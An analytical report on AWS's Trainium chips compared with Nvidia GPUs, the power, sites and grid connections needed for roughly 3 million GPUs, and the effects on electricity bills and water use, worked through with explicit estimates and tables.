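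The result therefore depends on an estimate of what the two chips cost their owner. If Nvidia's cost were a fifth lower, at $1.85, Trainium3's advantage would shrink but still be large, at about 1.8 times.

The two chips ran at almost the same speed in the test, although a Blackwell Ultra is rated twice as fast as a Trainium3 at FP8 and probably about six times as fast at FP4, the precision used in the test. Agents send long requests and receive short answers. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) gives a median of about 142,000 tokens in and 444 out for AgentX's first set of sessions. Moving data can limit such work as much as arithmetic does.

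The test isn't fully independent of Amazon. Faisal reported that the Trainium3 results were a preview submitted by Amazon itself. Annapurna's engineers also helped SemiAnalysis validate its separate measurements of the chip's components. SemiAnalysis publishes the benchmark's code and data, so others can repeat the work, but the comparison used only one model. Trainium3 was also slower to begin answering, producing its first token within 4.5 seconds for 90% of requests, compared with 1.8 seconds for Nvidia.

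On the whole, the test supports Amazon's claim that Trainium is cheap for inference, and by a wider margin than Amazon had claimed for Trainium2. It is much weaker evidence about the August plan, because Vera Rubin was the exception and most of the 2 million GPUs will probably be Rubins. The test also doesn't cover training.

### How a customer chooses

A company renting accelerators from AWS usually already has software, probably written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs. Developers have spent years building libraries and tools on CUDA. To move to Trainium, the company has to switch to Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, and find out which parts of its code no longer work.

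Amazon has made it easier to move to Trainium. Users of PyTorch, the most common toolkit for writing AI models, once had to relearn how to write a training program for the chip. With the new version, they should in theory have to change little more than the device name, from "cuda" to "neuron", according to Chen and Patel (2026) in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*. SemiAnalysis's engineers enjoyed using Trainium3 for a couple of weeks, despite a few bugs, but Chen and Patel still judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

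The gap matters more for research than for inference. A company that serves one model to millions of users can adapt it to Trainium once and benefit for months. Researchers try many designs, any of which may need a feature that Neuron lacks. Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its models and to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

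Whether moving is worthwhile depends on the size of the bill. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on GPUs and Trainium offers 30% better price-performance. The same work would then cost $1 million ÷ 1.3, or about $770,000. The saving is 23%, not 30%. If adapting the software costs $1.5 million, the company recovers the money in six and a half months. A company with a tenth of that bill and the same engineering costs would need more than five years, by which time both chips would be obsolete. (The bill and the engineering cost are invented.)

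Large, steady users therefore have the most to gain from Trainium, and smaller companies have good reason to stay with Nvidia even if Amazon's claims are true. A company that also uses other clouds, or might want to leave AWS, has another reason to stay with Nvidia, because CUDA programs run on Nvidia GPUs anywhere.

Availability, rather than price, can determine which chip a customer uses. When Trainium3 is nearly fully subscribed, a customer who wants it may have to use GPUs or wait.

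### What AWS gains from each

Trainium is the better business for AWS whenever a customer will accept it. Jassy expects that, at scale, it will save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expects it to give AWS an operating margin on inference several percentage points higher than other companies' chips would.

The AgentX costs show how AWS could charge less and still earn more. A job that costs AWS $100 on Trainium3 costs it $228 on Blackwell Ultra. If AWS adds 50% to its cost on the GPU, the customer pays $342 and AWS keeps $114. If AWS prices Trainium to give 30% better price-performance, the customer pays $263 and AWS keeps $163. The 50% markup is an assumption, and the costs are SemiAnalysis's best case for Trainium. With a smaller cost advantage, AWS would have to choose between a lower price and a higher profit.

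AWS can't earn that $163 from a customer who insists on CUDA, or from chips it has already promised to someone else. If AWS didn't offer these customers Nvidia GPUs, they would often rent them from a competitor. Jassy acknowledges in his letter that AWS "will always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA". GPUs also carry less risk if a large customer leaves, because AWS can rent them to almost anyone.

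Trainium couldn't quickly fill the gap anyway. Matching the FP8 rating of 2 million Rubins would take about 14 million Trainium3 chips. Combining Garman's inference ratio with the AgentX result gives nearly 5 million instead. Both are rough estimates, and either would be a huge addition to a product that is almost sold out.

Amazon nevertheless plans to sell some Trainium chips to other companies. Jassy had called this "quite possible" in his letter, and he put it more strongly on the July earnings call. In October he said sales would start in 2027, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) narrows the start to late 2027 and quotes Jassy's description of a multibillion-dollar business. Ehsan noted that Amazon had not stated important terms.

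Until now, customers could use Trainium only by renting it from AWS. Selling the chips would let customers put them in their own data centres and would make Amazon a direct competitor of Nvidia, its supplier. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, see an opening for Amazon in the "huge markups" of rival chip sellers. They also trace the plan to a reorganisation in December 2025, when Amazon moved Annapurna into a group under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy, not Garman. The people who sell Trainium now have a different boss from those who buy GPUs for AWS. While Trainium is scarce, every chip Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out.

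### The Nvidia technology around Trainium

Amazon and Nvidia are also combining their products. NVLink is Nvidia's fast link between the GPUs in a rack, and NVLink Fusion is the version that other companies can build into their own chips. AWS adopted it in December 2025, eight months before the August deal. Amazon said then that it was designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion and to fit into racks that could also hold GPU servers. Those racks would use MGX, Nvidia's modular design.

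The common rack may matter as much to AWS as the link. With Nvidia's design, AWS can use the same suppliers for frames, cooling and power equipment, and it no longer has to engineer a complete rack for every generation of Trainium, as NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* points out. AWS could also choose the chip later, since a hall fitted out for MGX racks could take GPUs or Trainium, within the limits of its power and cooling.

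Custom memory was added in August. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor. Its speed often limits inference, because the chip has to read a model's parameters again for each new token. A Trainium3 reads 4.9 terabytes a second, so reading its full 144 gigabytes takes about 29 milliseconds. If parameters filled the memory, one user could receive at most about 34 tokens a second, though a single reading can serve many users at once. With Trainium4's planned specifications, the limit would be about 85 tokens a second.

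Annapurna will now work with Nvidia's own version of this memory, NVHBM. Amazon says only that the technology, together with memory suppliers, "would give Trainium access" to faster and more efficient memory. Amazon gives no date and doesn't name a generation of Trainium, so the agreement to work on NVHBM doesn't yet make it part of Trainium4's specifications.

The third part concerns the Vera CPU. Each Vera Rubin board pairs one Vera with two GPUs, according to Wccftech. AWS would get about 1 million Veras if all 2 million GPUs came on such boards, but its other Rubin products may use different CPUs. AWS also intends to offer Vera for work that doesn't need a GPU, such as running code that AI agents write. Vera will compete there with Amazon's Graviton, whose fifth generation gained new instances at re:Invent.

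### Dependence or hedging

The August deal may be a sign that AWS still needs Nvidia. AWS is buying millions of GPUs after years of work on Trainium, and future Trainium systems may contain Nvidia's links and memory. If they do, Nvidia will earn money even when customers choose Amazon's chip, and AWS will rely on a competitor to keep supplying those parts.

Other evidence suggests that AWS is hedging, and the announcements at re:Invent added to it. The new figures for Trainium4 are for NeuronLink, Amazon's own connection between chips, so AWS has not given up its alternative to NVLink. AWS also introduced Trainium3SR, which adds a chip with very fast on-board memory to generate tokens faster. Dotson (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Amazon's language model Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens a second on the new system, compared with 400 on Trainium3 alone.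 These speeds are Amazon's own figures, and the system is in limited preview. AWS is developing it even though the March deal with Nvidia already includes Groq inference chips.

Whether AWS uses Trainium or Nvidia chips depends on who chooses. On Bedrock, customers pay for a model's output and seldom care which chip produced it, so AWS can choose Trainium, and mostly does. Customers who rent machines and bring their own software choose the chip themselves, and many will keep choosing Nvidia. AWS depends on Nvidia for this rental business and probably will through 2028, because Trainium4 doesn't arrive until late 2027 and customers have already reserved much of it. Trainium still gives AWS a better bargaining position and a cheaper way to run its own services.

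## Estimating the electricity the GPUs will need

If AWS installs about 1 million Blackwell Ultras and 2 million Rubins, they will need roughly 8 GW of IT power, and the sites that house them will draw about 9.4 GW. Both figures are estimates, and they come from a short formula:

site power = number of GPUs × rack power ÷ GPUs per rack × PUE

Everything before the PUE gives the IT power, and the PUE adds cooling and other overheads.

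For example, a rack of 72 GPUs that draws 137 kilowatts (kW) uses 1.9 kW per GPU. At that rate, 3 million GPUs would need 5.7 GW of IT power. At 3 kW each, they would need 9 GW. The first rate is about right for Blackwell Ultra and the second is slightly low for Rubin, so neither suits a mixture of the two.

### Rack power by generation

A GPU's power rating doesn't include the power used by much of the surrounding hardware. SemiAnalysis and Lockwood both give 1,400 watts for the Blackwell Ultra GPU in a GB300 rack. Lenovo Press's product guide, *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, lists 135 kW for the whole rack.

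| Part of the rack | Power |
|---|---|
| 72 GPUs at 1.4 kW | 100.8 kW |
| 36 CPUs at 0.3 kW | 10.8 kW |
| Everything else | 23.4 kW |
| Whole rack | 135 kW |

The third line is an estimate, found by subtraction. It covers the network adapters, drives, fans, the nine trays of switches that link the GPUs, and the power lost converting the rack's supply to 50 volts. Dividing the rack's 135 kW by its 72 GPUs gives 1.88 kW per GPU, a third more than the chip's rating.

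The power supplies in Lenovo's rack can total 264 kW, but using that figure as the rack's consumption would nearly double the estimate. The rack has six or eight supplies of 33 kW each, and the version with eight has spare capacity so that the rack can keep running if one fails.

Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised the Rubin chip's power rating by 500 watts, to 2,300 watts. At that rating, the GPUs in a rack of 72 need 166 kW. Nvidia gives 227 kW for the full rack in its documentation, again more than a third above the total for the GPUs.

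That figure is for MaxP, the highest of the GPU's power settings. A lower setting, MaxQ, gives the most work per watt. The trade site Hashrate Index lists the rack at about 190 kW on MaxQ and 230 kW on MaxP.

| Generation | Rack power | GPUs per rack | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 135 kW | 72 | 1.88 kW |
| Rubin, MaxQ | about 190 kW | 72 | 2.64 kW |
| Rubin, MaxP | 227 kW | 72 | 3.15 kW |
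| Rubin Ultra, as announced | up to 600 kW | 144 | up to 4.17 kW |

The table's figures for the first two generations are fairly reliable. GIGABYTE, another manufacturer, lists slightly higher maximums, 140 kW in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* and 240 kW in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, but both are within 6% of the table's figures. AWS's own racks may differ by a similar amount.

The Rubin Ultra figure is much weaker. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks* reproduces an Nvidia roadmap on which 600 kW is the upper limit for the Kyber design, and Nvidia has reportedly dropped the four-die chip meant for it. A two-die version would probably draw about as much as a Rubin. (The number of GPUs per rack matters here too. Dividing 600 kW by 72 instead of 144 gives 8.3 kW per GPU, twice the correct answer.)

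### AWS's PUE, and three cases

AWS reported a global average PUE of 1.15 for 2024. That average covers all kinds of AWS buildings, including many that cool ordinary servers with air, so it may not match the PUE of the ones that will hold these GPUs.

Nvidia designed the Rubin rack to run on cooling water as warm as 45°C. In a cool climate, outside air can carry away most of the heat without chillers, which use a lot of electricity. Nvidia says a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need some for much of the year and chillers in the worst heat. A range of 1.10 to 1.20 allows for both climates.

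The low and central cases below use the most likely mix of chips, based on present evidence. The high case assumes that Rubin Ultra arrives on time in its original form.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.0 million, 135 kW racks | 1.0 million, 135 kW racks | 0.5 million, 140 kW racks |
| Rubin | 2.0 million, 190 kW racks | 2.0 million, 227 kW racks | 1.5 million, 240 kW racks |
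| Rubin Ultra | None | None | 1.0 million, 600 kW racks |
| IT power | 7.2 GW | 8.2 GW | 10.1 GW |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Site power | 7.9 GW | 9.4 GW | 12.2 GW |

The central case works out like this:

Blackwell Ultra: 1,000,000 × 135 kW ÷ 72 = 1.875 GW

Rubin: 2,000,000 × 227 kW ÷ 72 = 6.306 GW

Site power: (1.875 + 6.306) × 1.15 = 9.4 GW

The formula counts only the racks that contain GPUs. A working cluster also needs storage and a network between the racks, which could add substantially to the total. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for 1,152 GPUs, or 4.3 kilowatts each. The 16 racks holding those GPUs account for only 3.6 of the 5 megawatts.

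Supermicro doesn't make clear whether the 5 megawatts include cooling. Using its figure for the 2 million Rubins raises the central case from 9.4 GW to 10.8 GW if they do, and to 12.1 GW if they don't. Five megawatts is a round planning number and probably includes some slack. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows 1.2 megawatts for eight racks of the previous generation, or 150 kW per rack, which also suggests a higher total, though less strongly. The central case is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but the high case is large enough to cover the missing equipment.

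The total could also be smaller, at about 2.25 million GPUs, if the August plan includes those of the million GPUs from March that Nvidia had not yet delivered. Removing 750,000 Blackwell Ultras from the central case lowers the power estimate to 7.8 GW.

### Peak load, average load and energy

All these figures describe how much power AWS has to provide for, which is more than the GPUs will use on average. They are based on thermal design power (TDP), the power level engineers use to plan a rack's electricity and cooling. Nvidia warns that TDP "is not a prediction of observed workload power". A rack can also briefly exceed its TDP, and Lenovo gives a peak of up to 155 kW for its 135 kW rack.

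Which power figure to use depends on what it is for. Nvidia advises operators to size the wiring and cooling near the racks for MaxP, since any one rack may run at full power, but to size the building's main water loop for MaxQ. The electricity bill depends on average power use.

During training, the GPUs calculate and wait in step, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls together and the peaks don't cancel out, as Nvidia explains in an article on the GB300. The rack smooths these swings by capping its power, storing some energy, and making GPUs burn electricity when their work suddenly stops. This last measure wastes some energy but protects the grid connection.

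Inference is less uniform, because different racks are busy at different times. Nvidia sells software that shifts one rack's unused power allowance to another, and says a site designed for it can hold up to 40% more GPUs on the same power. If that gain is relative to racks at MaxP, and AWS achieved all of it for the 2 million Rubins, the central case would fall to about 7.3 GW, which is below even the low case. But 40% is Nvidia's own upper limit, and reaching it requires a building designed for 45°C cooling water.

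Annual energy use equals site power multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year and by utilisation, which here means average draw as a share of the planned power. The utilisation rates below are assumptions.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 7.9 GW | 9.4 GW | 12.2 GW |
| Utilisation | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Energy per year | 41 TWh | 58 TWh | 85 TWh |
| Compared with US electricity use | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

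The US Energy Information Administration puts national electricity use at a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The percentages give only a sense of scale, because AWS plans to spread the GPUs across its cloud regions, many of which are outside the United States. They are also for a full year with all 3 million GPUs running, which can't happen before 2029.

Treating the planned power as the average would give 82 TWh in the central case, about 40% too much at the assumed utilisation.

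Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of IT power. The central case needs 8.2 GW of IT power, equal to between eight and nine sites of that size, and the high case needs the equivalent of nearly 11 sites. Dividing the 9.4 GW of site power by Epoch AI's IT power figure would overstate the number of sites by more than one.

### What AWS says it is adding

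Amazon has described AWS's growth in gigawatts several times since October 2025.

| When | What Amazon said |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AWS added 3.8 GW in 12 months, had twice its 2022 capacity, and would double again by the end of 2027 |
| Shareholder letter, 2026 | AWS added 3.9 GW in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027 |
| July 2026 | AWS is on track to have double its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027 |

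Amazon reported adding 3.8 GW in the twelve months to September 2025 and 3.9 GW in calendar year 2025. These periods share nine months, so adding the figures would count most of the capacity twice. In October 2025, Jassy expected AWS to add at least 1 GW more in the fourth quarter, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). On that basis, AWS added at least 4.8 GW in the fifteen months to December 2025.

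The first two statements left some doubt about the starting point for the doubling. On the July 2026 earnings call, Jassy compared capacity at the end of 2027 with what "we had in '25", which settled the year (Statementdog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). He didn't say whether he meant October, when he first announced the target, or the end of the year. AWS was due to add at least 1 GW between those dates, so after doubling, the choice changes the final total by 2 GW or more.

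It is also unclear whether Amazon's gigawatt figures are for IT power or for whole sites. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quoted Jassy's explanation that the capacity "consists of power, data center and chips", which suggests only that he was counting finished capacity with machines in it. The comparisons below assume whole sites.

The next table spreads the central case over Amazon's timetable, with the March plan split evenly between 2026 and 2027.

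| Year | GPUs added | Site power |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 million Blackwell Ultras | 1.1 GW |
| 2027 | 0.5 million Blackwell Ultras, 1 million Rubins | 4.7 GW |
| 2028 | 1 million Rubins | 3.6 GW |
| Total | 3 million | 9.4 GW |

In 2027, the new Nvidia GPUs alone would need more power than AWS added for all purposes in 2025. The whole plan would use about 2.4 years of power additions at the 2025 rate. AWS also has other equipment to install, so it must add power much faster than it did in 2025 to carry out the plan. Doubling its power capacity by the end of 2027 could be fast enough, depending on how much capacity it started with.

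### How much is left for other machines

None of Amazon's statements in the table gives AWS's total capacity, but those from October 2025 set rough limits on it. If AWS had doubled its capacity since 2022, half of the total was new. AWS had added 3.8 GW in the latest year alone, so the new half was at least 3.8 GW and the total was at least 7.6 GW.

If AWS added at most 3.8 GW in each of the two years before that, the new half is at most 11.4 GW and the total is at most about 23 GW. If AWS added half as much in each of those years (1.9 GW), the total is about 15 GW. All three totals ignore any capacity that AWS closed.

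Doubling means adding roughly the same amount again in 2026 and 2027. By the end of 2027, AWS should have installed 2 million of the 3 million GPUs, which need 5.8 GW.

| Estimated capacity in 2025 | Added by the end of 2027 | Left after the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 GW (minimum) | 7.6 GW | 1.8 GW |
| 15 GW (middle) | 15 GW | 9 GW |
| 23 GW (maximum) | 23 GW | 17 GW |

The remaining power has to run new Trainium chips, storage and ordinary servers. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) described two large Trainium commitments that total as much as 7 GW: about 2 GW for OpenAI, starting to grow in 2027, and up to 5 GW for Anthropic.

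That is contracted capacity, which customers have agreed to take but AWS may not have built. AWS says it has already added the 3.9 GW for 2025. Capacity is "energised" once it has a live electricity supply, and only energised capacity can run a GPU. On the October 2026 earnings call, Jassy said Amazon could see capacity deals of hundreds of megawatts, and some of gigawatts, into 2029 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Adding deals like these to AWS's existing capacity would count data centres that may not open for years.

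Even so, the Trainium commitments help narrow the range. In the minimum case, only 1.8 GW would be left for Trainium and everything else, which is less than OpenAI's commitment alone. AWS could still meet its Trainium commitments if most of that capacity came after 2027, or if it freed power by retiring older machines. But AWS's ordinary cloud business is growing too, so its capacity in 2025 was probably well above 7.6 GW. In the middle case, all 7 GW of Trainium would fit by the end of 2027, leaving about 2 GW for ordinary servers.

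Two gigawatts isn't much for a business of that size. AI also increases demand for ordinary servers, because agents run their tools mostly on CPUs, as Jassy pointed out on the July call. He also said that AWS wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027, and that customers had already reserved most of what it would add in 2027. If new sites open late, AWS will have to decide whether GPUs, Trainium or ordinary servers get power first.

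The last million GPUs come after the period the doubling target covers. They need another 3.6 GW in 2028, nearly as much as AWS added in all of 2025.

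## Finding sites, buildings and power for the GPUs

Jassy said in October 2026 on the podcast of venture-capital firm a16z that AWS commits to a data-centre building about two years before it opens but buys the servers only months ahead. If the Nvidia plan follows this pattern, AWS has to commit to the last buildings for its 3 million GPUs by about the end of 2026, but could wait until 2028 to buy many of the GPUs.

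### From land to a running rack

*亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (AGI 2050, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, says Jassy's two years cover the land, the building and the power connection together. The table splits the work into steps. Its times are rough estimates for a large American site, based on general industry experience, not AWS's figures.

| Step | What has to happen | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
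| Site | AWS or a developer finds land near strong power lines, water and fibre | 3–12 months |
| Grid connection | The utility studies the new load, then builds a substation and any new lines | 1–5 years |
| Power contract | AWS and a supplier agree on quantity, price and term | 6–12 months |
| Permits | Local and state authorities approve the land use, building and generators | 3–18 months |
| Building | Contractors put up the shell and wire it | 12–24 months |
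| Cooling and electrical equipment | Suppliers deliver chillers, pumps and transformers | 1–3 years from order |
| Installation | Technicians connect and test the racks | Up to 5 months |

The five months for installation come from the gap between Nvidia's and Amazon's dates for the 2 million GPUs.

Even the shortest times for the first five steps add up to three years. AWS can finish in two years only if it starts with land that already has a grid connection or overlaps the steps, for example by ordering transformers before it has its permits. Overlapping the steps wastes money when AWS fails to get a permit.

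The grid connection is the hardest step to speed up. AWS can hire more builders, but it usually has to wait for the utility to build the substation, and large transformers have recently taken two years or more to arrive.

### How much AWS could still cancel

If buildings need two years' notice, work on those for GPUs that start running in 2027 began in 2025, before AWS and Nvidia announced either part of the plan. The announcements were therefore partly decisions about what to put into buildings already under way.

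Jassy argues that the risk is limited because AWS can order servers on short notice. According to 叶's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, if AWS finds it doesn't need to fill a data centre, it doesn't buy the equipment. The building also keeps its value longer than the servers. Jassy told analysts in July that a data centre can earn money for more than 30 years and house five or six generations of servers, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

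If demand collapsed in January 2028, AWS would have about 1 million GPUs left to install that year under Amazon's schedule. Assuming it orders GPUs six months ahead and installs them at an even rate, it would already be committed to about 500,000 of them. It could cancel the other 500,000, a sixth of the whole plan, but it would still own or rent all the buildings.

AWS probably has less freedom than that. Jassy was talking about servers in general, but Nvidia's GPUs are scarce enough that a large buyer may have to order them much earlier. He also said AWS had already sold a large part of its 2028 capacity, and it can't leave a building empty if a customer has reserved the machines meant for it.

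It could, however, fill some of the space with Trainium4 instead, and so cut its GPU order without cutting its total capacity.

### Three campuses in Louisiana

On 23 February 2026, AWS announced its first two Louisiana data centre campuses, in Caddo and Bossier parishes (counties), at a planned cost of $12 billion. CommercialSearch's *Amazon, STACK Eye $12B of Louisiana Data Centers* puts each at 2 to 3 million square feet. In August, AWS added a third campus for $6 billion, which will occupy part of a 313-acre industrial park in Shreveport.

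AWS had not disclosed the third campus's power capacity when it announced the site, according to CRN's *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center*. The $18 billion in spending gives a rough idea of the size of all three campuses, but the estimate depends on whether that figure includes servers. The estimates below assume $12 million per megawatt of IT power for a building with its electrical and cooling equipment, and $45 million per megawatt for one full of GPUs.

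Buildings only: $18 billion ÷ $12 million = 1,500 MW

Buildings and servers: $18 billion ÷ $45 million = 400 MW

At 3.15 kW per GPU, that is enough power for about 130,000 to 480,000 Rubins, or 4–16% of the 3 million, if the campuses held nothing else. The utility's filings with the Louisiana Public Service Commission are the best place to find a firmer figure.

That utility is Southwestern Electric Power (SWEPCO), part of American Electric Power, as Tomich (2026) reported in *Amazon plans $12B Louisiana data center complex*. Amazon will pay for all the new energy infrastructure its sites need, according to Technology Magazine's *How Amazon's US$12bn Data Centre Plans Serve the Community*. Amazon describes this as paying for "its own energy and utility infrastructure". That clearly includes a substation that serves only the campus, but it is less clear whether it includes a regional power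 line that also serves households.

In February, builders were due to start within weeks, and the sites were to open in phases over several years, according to Construction Owners' *Louisiana Lands $12B Amazon Data Center Investment* (2026). By Jassy's two-year rule, the first buildings would open in early 2028 and the third campus in about August 2028. Installation could take up to five more months, so the third campus might not run any GPUs before 2029. It could open sooner if the developer began work before the announcement.

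Stack Infrastructure is developing the Louisiana campuses and owns them, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Earmarks $12 Billion for Louisiana Data Centers*. AWS will therefore probably be a tenant, and tenants usually owe rent even when a building is empty.

Amazon expects the three campuses to create up to 750 full-time jobs, which works out at one for every $24 million of investment. It has also promised up to $400 million for public waterworks. In return, the state offered training for workers and expects Amazon to use its sales-tax exemption for data centres, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Selects Louisiana for $12 Billion Data Center Campuses*. At Louisiana's 5% state sales tax, an exemption on $1 billion of servers is worth $50 million. AWS replaces servers every five or six years, so the benefit could recur several times during a building's life. (The state gives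 up that revenue only if AWS would have come without the exemption.)

Amazon's local grants are tiny compared with the $18 billion it plans to invest in northwest Louisiana. They had totaled nearly $500,000 by August, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*.

### Power from a nuclear plant next door

In Texas, by contrast, AWS will power a planned campus directly from the nuclear plant next to it instead of through the public grid, an arrangement known as "behind the meter". In February 2026, Amazon signed a 20-year contract with the power company Vistra for up to 1.2 GW from the plant, Comanche Peak (S&P Global, 2026).

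At a PUE of 1.15 and 3.15 kW per GPU, 1.2 GW could run about 330,000 Rubins. The plant already exists, and the campus doesn't need long new power lines to receive the power. This avoids two of the slowest steps in the table.

But other customers already use the plant's 2.5 GW. If AWS takes almost half, other power stations in Texas will have to replace that electricity, and in the short run many of them will burn gas. The deal therefore gives AWS low-carbon electricity without necessarily adding any to the system. Another 3.4 GW is planned at the site, which would add some, but new reactors take far longer to build than data centres.

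Amazon has also invested in X-energy, a developer of small nuclear reactors, and has more than 5 GW of X-energy projects in its pipeline. X-energy hasn't yet put a commercial reactor into service, so these projects are very unlikely to power any of the GPUs by the end of 2028.

A long power contract also makes it harder for AWS to cut back. A 20-year contract spans three or four generations of servers, and AWS may have to pay for the electricity or resell it even if it doesn't buy the next generation.

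### What dense racks change in a building

A hall with 10 megawatts of IT power can support about 1,000 ordinary racks at 10 kW each, but only 44 Rubin racks at 227 kW. Those 44 racks would fit in a small corner of the hall, so the limit is how much power the building can deliver to one spot and how much heat it can remove.

Air can't easily carry that much heat. To cool a 227 kW rack with air that warms by 15°C on the way through, fans would have to move about 12.5 cubic metres every second. Water warming by the same amount needs a flow of only 3.6 litres a second. (Both figures are estimates from the heat capacity of air and water.)

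Dense racks therefore use liquid cooling. Pumps send coolant through metal plates on top of the chips, and a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate loop, which carries it out of the building. The coolant circulates in a sealed system and needs little topping up (Axios, *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback*, 2026). Removing the heat from the building takes more water than this if the operator uses evaporation. Chillers avoid evaporation but use more electricity.

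For its first Blackwell racks, AWS designed the In-Row Heat Exchanger, which stands beside the racks and uses fans to move heat from the liquid coolant into the air of the hall. AWS can therefore put liquid-cooled GPUs into buildings designed for air cooling without rebuilding them. Amazon cools most of those buildings with outside air for most of the year.

The wiring has to change as well. A 227 kW rack running entirely at 50 volts needs about 4,500 amps, which takes very thick copper. At 800 volts, the level Nvidia has chosen for its Kyber racks, the same power needs 284 amps. The heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so the loss in the same wire would fall by a factor of about 250.

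These changes weaken Jassy's point about 30-year buildings. The shell and the grid connection may well last that long, but AWS might have to replace much of the cooling and wiring when rack power doubles or triples.

### Household electricity bills

Data centres can raise household electricity bills in two main ways. A utility may build lines and power plants for them and charge part of the cost to all its customers, or the data centres' demand may push up the market price of electricity across a region.

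The average US household electricity price rose by 27% between 2020 and 2025, according to *FAQ* (Regan, 2026), a page on Amazon's sustainability site. Consumer prices in general rose by nearly a quarter over the same period, so most of that increase was in line with inflation. The national average can still hide large increases in areas with many data centres.

Amazon's main reply is a study by the consultancy E3, which Amazon calls independent. It found that Amazon pays the full cost of serving its data centres and sometimes more. Power Magazine reported critics' objection that the study looks at the costs of individual facilities and misses wider spending on transmission and generation. This gap is serious because those costs are the most likely to be passed on to other customers.

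Garman (2026), in *The race our nation can't afford to lose*, blames an old and neglected grid for most of the increases. He points out that costs have risen in some states with many data centres, such as Illinois, and fallen in others, such as Indiana and Mississippi. This comparison shows that data centres don't always lead to higher bills, but not what bills would have been without them. A Mississippi utility that Amazon quotes in its defence expects Amazon's payments to "reduce bill increases by 16%" over the next few years. A $10 monthly increase would become $8.40, so customers would still pay more than before.

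In March 2026, Amazon and six other companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to get the new generation they need from "new or otherwise additive power plants" and to pay its full cost, along with the full cost of all new power-delivery upgrades (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Signed*, 2026). The pledge is voluntary (Power Magazine, *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*). Amazon repeated the promise in a letter quoted by KTVZ but didn't explain how it would calculate its share of transmission costs.

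State regulators and individual contracts therefore matter more than the pledge. Amazon says it has taken part in rate cases in five states, including Indiana and Virginia, to make sure it pays its full costs.

The most important terms are how long AWS must keep paying and the minimum it owes if it uses less power than planned. In a hypothetical example that ignores interest, a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for a campus and recovers the money evenly over 30 years. If the campus closes after 10 years, $667 million is still outstanding, or about $1,330 for each of the utility's 500,000 other customers. Jassy's freedom to leave a building empty protects Amazon's shareholders, but without a minimum payment, the utility's other customers could bear the loss.

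### Golf courses and water

Jassy said on the podcast that golf courses use more water in two days than Amazon's data centres do in a year. Amazon reported using 2.5 billion gallons in 2025. By one estimate, US golf courses use 531 billion gallons a year:

531 billion ÷ 365 = 1.45 billion gallons a day

2.5 billion ÷ 1.45 billion = 1.7 days

The claim is correct on these figures. It slightly understates the difference between golf's water use and Amazon's, because Amazon's total is worldwide and the golf figure covers only the United States. Jassy's other comparison, that golf uses 200 times as much water, restates the same fact and adds no evidence.

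Amazon's reported water use of 2.5 billion gallons in 2025 leaves out leased sites, construction and the water that power stations use to generate the company's electricity (Oladimeji, 2026, *Amazon data centers consumed 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025*). AWS leases about as much floor space as it owns. If Stack's Louisiana campuses are leased, their water use would be missing from the total too.

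The electricity makes the biggest difference. Amazon says its data centres use 0.12 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. If that figure and the 2.5 billion gallons cover the same sites, those sites used about 79 TWh of electricity in 2025. The last row of the table assumes that generating each kilowatt-hour takes one litre of water, which is too low for a nuclear plant with cooling towers and too high for a wind farm.

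| Water included | Gallons a year | Days of US golf |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use, as Amazon reports it | 2.5 billion | 1.7 |
| With leased sites, if they use as much again | 5 billion | 3.4 |
| Amazon's reported use plus electricity generation | 23 billion | 16 |

Golf still uses far more water in every row. But Garman's claim that it uses about 200 times more than "all of Amazon's data centers" is too strong, because Amazon's figure excludes leased data centers.

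National totals also don't show whether a given town has enough water. Garman says the average Amazon data centre uses less than 13,000 gallons a day, the same as 42 households. Amazon cools with outside air about 90% of the time and needs most of its water in hot weather. If all the water use fell within the other 10% of the year, the average site would need up to 130,000 gallons a day then, as much as 420 households. A town has to size its pipes and pumps for those days, when residents also use the most water. This may be one reason Amazon is offering Louisiana $400 million for waterworks.

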